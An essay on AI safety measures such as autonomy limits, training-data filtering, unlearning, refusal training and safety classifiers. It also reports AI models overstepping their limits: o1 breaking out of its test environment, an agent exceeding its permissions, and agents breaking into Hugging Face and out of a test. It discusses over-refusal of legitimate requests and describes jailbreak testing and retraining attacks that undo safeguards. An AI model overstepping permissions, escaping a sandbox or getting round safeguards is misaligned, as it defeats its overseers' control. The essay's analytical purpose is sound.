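This answer works less well for skills that need a realistic environment. A model that learns to repair software by trial and error has to run commands while it learns, and the OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September 2026 was still in training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that training AI systems to be more effective also makes them more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra fits this argument, since it gave up less easily but also overstepped its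 permissions more often.

Aguirre partly concedes the point, writing that raising any one of his three properties very high tends to raise the other two, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be bad at planning ahead, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either limit would make the systems much less useful. A chemist may need a 20-step synthesis, which requires planning ahead, and a doctor who asks about a patient usually wants to know which treatment to give.

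### Narrow tasks that need broad knowledge

Restricting generality raises a different problem, because many narrow tasks, such as driving, require broad knowledge. Aguirre notes that fairly small AI systems can drive reasonably well. But a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for public roads. For example, it may have to recognise that a child could follow a ball into the street.

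As a compromise, Aguirre suggests that developers with a fixed amount of computation could use half for general training and half to make the model excellent at a few tasks. This might produce a system with superhuman skill in its speciality and nearly human ability elsewhere. It would probably drive or translate better than a system trained only for that task, but it would be much less narrow. Its owner would have to rely on refusals, permissions or further training to limit it to its speciality.

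Drexler avoids some of this difficulty by limiting the task instead of the knowledge. His translator can know a lot of chemistry as long as it only translates. This works if the service accepts only texts to translate, but if users can give it other instructions, they can ask it a chemistry question.

People can also combine narrow services into a general system. Suppose one service searches scientific papers, another writes plans and a third runs code. A short program that passes each result to the next service could turn them into a system that conducts research by itself. Drexler's own design includes services that coordinate other services, and he warns that AI services could help people build dangerous AGI agents.

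Aguirre favours combining parts, provided that people can understand and monitor how they work together. The whole could then be highly general and capable even though no single part comes close to AGI. He acknowledges that the parts might communicate more efficiently in a form people can't read, but he would give up that efficiency. Assembling a modular system may also take more engineering than training one giant network. He argues that limiting computation would make the giant network less available and the modular system more attractive.

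But having a person monitor the links between the parts also adds delay, so the pressure Gwern describes applies here too. A regulator who approves each service separately could miss what the services do together. Aguirre's compute limit counts connected systems as one, and a rule about autonomy or generality would need to do the same.

### What people would give up

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre claims that if society prevents a runaway to superintelligence, "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefits. His best evidence is the record of specialised systems. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. By Aguirre's figures, it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A system running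 at his proposed speed cap could perform AlphaFold's total, about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, in two seconds.

AlphaFold predicts protein structures, a problem unusually well suited to narrow AI. Its developers had a precise question, many known structures to learn from and a clear way to score the answers. Most office work has none of these. An engineer, for example, may have to read a vague complaint, find the cause in unfamiliar code, fix it and explain the change to a customer. Building a separate narrow tool for every combination of tasks would be impractical.

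General agents now do part of this work. Engineers at the software firm that He and colleagues studied used AI to double their merged pull requests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face have skills that a company could use to find weaknesses in its own systems. These examples show that general agents can do valuable work, but not how valuable it is. Twice as many pull requests may not mean twice as much useful software, and a narrower assistant might have produced some of the gain.

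Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models at the level of GPT-4 could drive 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth even if nobody trained a larger one. But this estimate doesn't show how much more a society would gain from better systems, which is what it would give up by stopping at that level.

How much a society loses depends on which property it gives up. Two hypothetical projects, each taking 100 days without AI, illustrate this. The first is medical research, with 40 days spent working out protein structures, 30 on desk work and 30 in the laboratory. The second replaces a company's old software, with 90 days of desk work and 10 days of waiting for customers to test the result. In this example, a narrow tool eliminates the protein work in the first project and 30 days of desk work in the second. An adviser that is general and intelligent but passive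 makes the remaining desk work three times as fast, and a general agent makes it ten times as fast.

| AI available | Medical research | New software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 days | 100 days |
| Narrow tool | 60 days | 70 days |
| Narrow tool and passive adviser | 40 days | 30 days |
| Narrow tool and general agent | 33 days | 16 days |

With these numbers, allowing only narrow tools adds 27 days to the research project and 54 to the software project, compared with allowing general agents. Also allowing passive advisers cuts these delays to 7 and 14 days. Aguirre's claim is therefore much more plausible for a limit on autonomy than for a limit on generality. However, the table leaves out labour costs. Someone has to work alongside the adviser throughout the desk work, while an agent may need only occasional supervision, so the difference would matter much more to a company that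 wants to run a hundred such projects.

Aguirre's estimate is also dated. He judged that society could probably manage tools comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025. Companies have since built agents into their daily work. Depending on where regulators set the thresholds, a rule that would once have prevented future products might now remove products people already use.

### Cures that come later

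Aguirre admits that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". People who die in the meantime won't benefit from a later cure. He replies that medical progress would do little good if unstable AI development led to global war or the collapse of society, and that doctors and researchers with AI tools should first have a chance to solve these medical problems.

He also argues that if AGI turns out to offer some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, people can wait to build it until they know how to make it safe, and almost everyone will still benefit. If they rush and lose control, they may not get a second chance. He adds that a system is extremely hard to withdraw once it has spread.

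A simple calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose waiting delays the benefits of AGI by D years, while rushing adds a probability p of losing H years of those benefits. If waiting removes the added risk, it is the better choice when

p × H > D, or p > D/H

Someone who counts only the next 40 years, roughly the remaining life of a middle-aged person, should accept a ten-year delay if rushing adds more than a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe. For someone who counts the next 1,000 years, the threshold is 1 per cent. Both thresholds would be lower if the calculation included everything else people would lose in a catastrophe, above all their lives.

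People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to wait, because some are thinking of patients alive today and others of many future generations. The calculation also assumes that people use the delay to make AGI safer. If they learn nothing in those ten years, they will have postponed the cures and will face the same risk at the end.

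## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

A developer can keep a model general and try to leave out only the most dangerous subjects. The model could still write software and explain cell biology, but it would know little about how to make a virus more infectious. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing, and it will still have the knowledge it had been refusing to share. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards with at most several hundred steps of retraining, each of which adjusts the model's parameters once.

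Developers can filter dangerous text out of the training data, or they can train on it but confine what the model learns from it to parameters they later delete. They can also train a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning.

### Measuring ignorance

Most experiments on weapons knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its questions cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each biology question has four answer choices, so a model that guesses scores about 25 per cent.

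A model can answer many of these multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions. They removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, correct for guessing with the formula

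K = (a₁ − c) / (a₀ − c)

Here a₀ is the score of an ordinary model, a₁ is the score of the filtered model, c is the score from guessing, and K is the share of the measured knowledge that remains.

### Filtering the training data

To filter, a developer checks every training document, discards those on the forbidden subject and trains a model from scratch on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues did most of the checking with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from biology papers. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The strictest filter discarded all the remaining documents, while milder ones passed some or all of them to a classifier for a second check.

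Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The scores in the table are percentages. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects.

| Filter | Biology, options together | Biology, options separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list, plus classifier in the last stage of training | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
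| Word list plus classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

By Chen and colleagues' formula, the filters removed 42 to 50 per cent of the measured knowledge when the model saw the answer options together, but 84 to 100 per cent when it didn't. Some of what remained when it saw them together may be skill at spotting the most likely option. The filter that needed the most computation added 0.83 per cent to the computation for training, including building the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall harm outside biology, but there was harm within it, which would matter to a biologist.

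Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured the effect on neighbouring subjects more directly. Their filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced the model's WMDP score from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the measured knowledge. They found no significant drop in ordinary chemistry and biology, code or prose, though the results for mathematics were noisy. But the unfiltered model knew little about these weapons to begin with, and Anthropic describes its size only as medium.

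Chen and colleagues' experiment also shows that choosing a filter is hard. The classifier that did best on test documents needed too much computing power to run on all the training data, so they tried using it to recheck what a classifier that needed less had flagged. Models trained with both checks did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained with no filter. An AI wrote the test documents, and the researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from them.

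Discarding whole documents is also crude, since a harmless news story may contain one dangerous sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the more thorough version, a placeholder replaced each medical token.

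The largest of these token-filtered models predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents only made a model about as bad as an unfiltered one trained with 1/30 of the computation. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than normal in biology, with no loss in other sciences. The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, and an attacker needs far less computation to teach it medicine than this factor suggests. The result also depends on accurate labels. The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made the filter much less effective.

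### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make removal less dependent on perfect labels. They reserved a small part of the model for the forbidden subject, here biology, and trained the model differently on three kinds of text:

- *Text labelled as biology* changes only the reserved parameters.
- *Text labelled as harmless* passes through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest learns to work without them.
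- *Unlabelled text* can change the whole model.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. Mislabelled text does less harm than it would with a filter, because once the reserved part starts to specialise, biology text mostly changes that part even without a label. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model trained on English and Spanish stories. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, less than 1 per cent as many.

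Their main experiment used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter that dropped biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their method removed more biology knowledge than either filter. In the neighbouring subjects, the model did worse than one trained with the weak filter but better than one trained with the strict filter. It also lost a little general knowledge, which they equate to training with 5 or 6 per cent less computation.

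That is several times what O'Brien and colleagues' filter requires, but the developer gets two models from one training run, one with the knowledge and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea by giving each sensitive capability its own removable module. The resulting model approximates five separate models trained on filtered data. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

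### Unlearning afterwards

Unlearning takes much less computation than training again from scratch, and it works on models that already exist. Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called RMU along with their benchmark. RMU trains the model further to keep its internal signals the same on harmless text and to push them towards a random pattern on forbidden text, so that the model can't make sense of the forbidden subject.

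However, most of the knowledge stays in the model after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of what RMU had suppressed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested another common method, NPO, on a model with 7 billion parameters. After unlearning, the model scored 26 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, close to guessing. Retraining on 60 samples from the forbidden texts raised the score to 63 per cent.

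Unlearning can also damage other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to test TAR, a method designed to resist retraining, partly because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and harmed unrelated skills.

Newer methods do better in their developers' own tests. In the experiment with 60 samples, a hardened version of NPO held the score to 36 per cent. *RepSelect* (2026) reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's probability of recalling the biology answers from 0.160 to 0.017, while RMU, with settings chosen to withstand retraining, left it at 0.159. An attack tailored to RepSelect recovered little, and less than ordinary retraining did.

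Other work from 2026 is more discouraging. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, and none prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough settings. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), nearly all the lost biology performance returned within 200 steps. That paper also offers a partial remedy for companies that keep their models on their own servers. They can reapply the unlearning with little compute after a customer retrains a model, but they can't do this to a copy that someone has downloaded.

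### How much retraining it takes

Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on a mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
| --- | --- |
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Removable parameters | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the original 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million. An attacker therefore needed roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the training set had contained, which suggests that the model was learning the subject from scratch. After RMU, an attacker needed less than a tenth of the amount in the training set.

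The advantage of filtering varies considerably between experiments. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, retraining took 13 times as long after filtering individual tokens as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as long after filtering whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, yet their models withstood over ten times as much retraining as models with other safeguards. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subjects. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back.

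That attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, while the model's original training took over 15,000 chip-hours. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is little retraining, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, because making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. That expense would stop an individual more reliably than a government. Much of it was for expert work, since the papers came from PubMed, a public database.

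They tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false biology as well. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the model's scores, perhaps because even false texts made it more familiar with the subject.

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still relearn it quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs mathematical examples in which a model has no information about the excluded data, yet a single step of retraining recovers the ability. These are special cases, but they mean that a developer has to attack the model to find out how long the protection lasts.

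The largest uncertainty is how well filtering works on larger models. O'Brien and colleagues' models have less than a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K2. Rathi and Radford found, encouragingly, that filtering left larger models further behind unfiltered ones. But larger models also needed less retraining, in proportion to their original training, to learn the filtered material. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), researchers don't yet know whether larger models need more extensive filtering, or when models can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text.

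Developers already filter the training data of models they release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, a genome model whose training data leave out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biology from the data for its open-weight language model. But Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work, so outsiders can't tell how well the filters on the largest models perform.

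### Dangerous information in the prompt

A language model uses the text it is given as well as what it learned in training. A filtered model can still read, summarise and follow instructions, so a user can paste in a paper that was not in its training data and ask questions about it. With a search tool, the model can find the paper itself.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal signals on forbidden subjects, largely prevented them from using it. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

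They point out that a person who can search for a paper can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing when one abstract contains the answer, but less so when an agent has to read 200 papers, reconcile their methods and explain why an experiment failed. A filtered model may be worse at this because it lacks an expert's background knowledge, but a test that supplies the answer doesn't measure that.

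According to Rathi and Radford, a model that doesn't know a subject has to reason about it at greater length, which gives a monitoring classifier more to detect. This helps defenders only if the developer runs the monitor, so it offers no protection when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small share of documents. It seems to work less well for manners and tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models sometimes became easier to prompt into bad behaviour, possibly because they hadn't learned to recognise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

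A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it, at least after token filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

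Dangerous knowledge is much harder to remove in programming than in virology. A developer could remove tutorials on known attacks, but a model that learns to find and repair faults in ordinary software also learns most of what it needs to exploit them. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026 used previously unknown flaws, so there were no descriptions of them to filter out. Removing all program code would probably work, but programming is one of the main reasons people buy these models. For computer security, developers have to rely more on classifiers and on restricting who gets full access.

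### What researchers and defenders lose

Vaccine makers are among the people who most need to know about dangerous viruses, so removing this knowledge from a model can make it less useful to them. O'Brien and colleagues' word list contains "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "bioinformatics", and their strictest filter discarded any document with two or more listed terms. On one set of test documents, the list caught 98 per cent of the relevant texts, but more than half of the texts it flagged were harmless. General exams can easily miss the resulting loss of useful knowledge because they contain few specialist questions.

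Removing knowledge from a model can also make it misleading. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but wrong answers to medical questions. One answer described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. A doctor who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, so a developer who removes a subject from a model should also train it to say that it can't help.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep a full version for approved laboratories, or let them connect the filtered model to a restricted library of papers. Rathi and Radford found that the developer could also restore the missing material with fairly little further training. A laboratory that downloads a filtered open-weight model has fewer choices, because the model's resistance to retraining hinders a vaccine researcher as much as an attacker. The researcher can still put papers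 in the prompt, which reduces the loss to legitimate users, but an attacker can do the same.

The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models and for small, well-defined areas such as enhancing viruses. Once an open-weight model is public, its developer can't recall it or force anyone to keep a classifier switched on. Filtering adds less than 1 per cent to computing costs, which seems reasonable if it makes an attacker gather thousands of specialist documents, even if a determined group can still do it. A company that runs its model on its own servers gains less from filtering because it has other ways to block dangerous answers, though filtering would still give some protection if somebody stole the model.

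Most of these benefits depend on what else people can download. If one developer filters its model and another releases an equally capable one without a filter, an attacker can choose the second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends research on filters that developers can share, which would spare each company from building its own.

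## Blocking some uses of a capable model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and restrict who can use it. The company can train the model to refuse certain requests, add classifiers that check requests and answers, and relax both for people whose identity and work it has verified. The model can then answer a verified virologist's question that it would refuse to answer for a stranger.

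### Trained refusals

Developers teach a capable model to refuse by training it further on forbidden requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Without the harmless examples, the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions poison, including a parent's question about cleaning products.

Trained refusals need no second model, but people can sometimes get past them with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer what it should refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar set of tests whose prompts came from attackers trying to defeat earlier models, which helps explain why those models did worse. Attackers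 who target Astra will probably find more weaknesses.

A developer can also make a model more cautious with a system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, shows the effect. Anthropic tested several models in seven languages, with and without its chatbot's system prompt, on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

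| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, without prompt | With prompt | Harmless requests refused, without prompt | With prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The prompt made every model safer but increased over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. For Fable 5.1, it prevented about 49 bad answers per 1,000 harmful requests and caused about three refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. Harmless requests are far more common, so the benefit is smaller relative to the added refusals than these rates suggest. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in its products, so users run into limits more often than the table shows.

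### Whether refusal training weakens reasoning

Training a model to refuse can also make it worse at other things. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Training two such models on examples of outright refusal made them safer but reduced their accuracy on reasoning tests by about 15 percentage points. Another set of safety examples reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less.

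*SAVeR²* (2026) defines this loss as

tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ)

where J is the model's score on reasoning tests, θ₀ stands for its parameters before safety training and θ for its parameters afterwards. If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax.

Later work suggests that much of the loss comes from the choice of training examples, which developers often take from another model or from human writers. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes that such examples differ too much from how the model being trained would reason, and that they should be rewritten to resemble the model's own output. Compared with ordinary training on the same two datasets, training on the rewritten examples improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 and 21.2 per cent while keeping the model about as safe. The loss also grew with the mismatch, which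 supports the explanation.

*SAVeR²* starts with a short warm-up on safety reasoning, then selects training questions of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that a program can check. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies had reduced the tax without removing it.

Making a model safer therefore doesn't always cause a 15-point loss. That figure comes from models that researchers first trained to reason and then trained to refuse, and it doesn't measure how much Astra or Fable lost, if anything. Developers can also avoid the problem by moving some of the safeguards into a separate classifier, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

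### Classifiers before and after 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the system on which Anthropic based its current filters. The researchers began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote training examples for everything on the list. The researchers used these to train one classifier to check requests and another to check each answer as it was written and stop it if it became dangerous. To cover a new danger, the developer adds it to the list and retrains the classifiers.

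Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The model failed to refuse 86 per cent of them on its own and under 5 per cent with the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

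*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that reduces these drawbacks. The final version starts with a probe, a simple calculation on signals the main model already produces, which takes almost no extra compute. As in Claude Code's auto mode, a second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, using a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. The table compares this design with earlier ones. One attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, which is a serious weakness.

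| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for requests and answers | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new design's clearest improvement is that it uses less computation. If the previous generation still added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model, the new design would add about 0.8 per cent.

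The other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, but the previous generation in their own comparison had already reached 0.073 per cent. The evidence for better resistance to attacks is that testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have expected to find about four, but if attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers in sequence, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

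Some filters still take a lot of compute to run. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers let it use tools, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost".

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose people send a million requests and ten of them are harmful. A filter that catches 95 per cent of harmful requests stops 9.5 of them on average. If it wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest, it also stops about 5,000 legitimate requests. The chance that a blocked request is harmful is

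9.5 / (9.5 + 5,000) ≈ 0.0019

or about one in 527. The filter is right about 99.5 per cent of the time, yet nearly everyone it blocks has done nothing wrong, because harmful requests are so rare.

| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Number blocked | Legitimate requests blocked per harmful request stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 526 |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 400 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 53 |

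The lower two rates are the refusal figures from the 2025 and 2026 papers. They are slightly higher than the true rates of mistaken refusal, since some of those refusals were presumably correct.

Raising the catch rate from 95 to 99 per cent would stop only 0.4 more harmful requests, while cutting wrongful blocks from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent would spare 4,500 legitimate ones. Which improvement matters more depends on the harm. It is reasonable to block 526 legitimate chemistry questions to stop one person from making a nerve agent, but not to block that many questions to stop one person from learning to pick a lock. A developer should therefore use strict filters only for a few very dangerous subjects.

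The example also doesn't account for attackers who try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts can show up in an account's history, so companies also look there for suspicious patterns.

Enforcing these limits takes away some of users' privacy. SecurityBrief Asia reports that with Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, Anthropic began storing business customers' traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over several requests. Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data. In September it let eligible customers use Fable without this storage while it prepared a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud.

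### One model with two sets of safeguards

A wrongful block does less harm if the user still gets an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed risky requests to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists the subjects of these requests as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output). Anthropic gave a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

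Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the company set the filters conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. The filters intervened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the much lower 0.05 per cent, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's filters cover more subjects. A programmer who starts ten sessions a day might lose the stronger model once every two days.

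The filters caught many ordinary questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they had sent people to the weaker model for asking about laboratory results, symptoms or school biology. An update in August reduced these biology interventions by about 85 per cent. At one point, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier that, it acknowledged, flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

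Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims a further reduction of around 60 per cent in cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session. Part of this came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still hands over requests to find flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't hold for a hospital that wants to check a medical device whose maker keeps the source code secret.

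Fable also hands over penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, and the writing of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic says Fable therefore performs nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. By comparison, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, while the newer Opus 5 succeeded in 131.

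Because Fable and Mythos share the same parameters, comparing their scores also gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent with its safeguards on. If the safeguards caused the whole gap, they prevented Fable from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The effect would probably be much smaller for someone who never works on security and much larger for a security engineer.

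The filters appear hard to defeat. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak and no way to get a complete working exploit from Fable alone. Gray Swan, another tester, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on only two. Anthropic, which commissioned and reported these tests, describes a successful jailbreak as extremely difficult rather than impossible.

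### What Astra does for different users

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's definition of that level includes finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems and developing ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews code for security problems and repairs them, but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real. Fortune (2026) reported before the release that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced abilities.

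OpenAI plans to extend access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests to general models, and Daybreak Red offers models specially trained for security work. OpenAI measured how many advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, each version would carry out:

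- GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards: 1.5 per cent
- GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue: 2.0 per cent
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model: 57.3 per cent
- GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red: 95.0 per cent

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference for these requests, because the model still refused them. A company that wants to give experts more access may therefore have to train a separate version of the model as well as remove the classifiers. Daybreak Blue may still help with simpler defensive work that the classifiers would have blocked, but this test didn't measure that.

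Astra also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky than from the general public. This makes sense if OpenAI identifies the right accounts, but a researcher who studies attacks may look a lot like an attacker.

OpenAI claims in its system card that Astra is safer than its predecessors and less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings, but the tests behind this claim left out the surrounding safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, the company expected these safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at first, and warned that they could interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially long agent tasks. When the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in software that another company has built on Astra, the task stops.

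### Who goes without

Average refusal rates don't show how unevenly wrongful blocks are spread among users. In the example with a million requests, suppose security researchers send 10,000 of them but account for half of the 5,000 wrongful blocks. The filter would wrongly block a quarter of the researchers' requests and only about 0.25 per cent of everyone else's. Biologists can face a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

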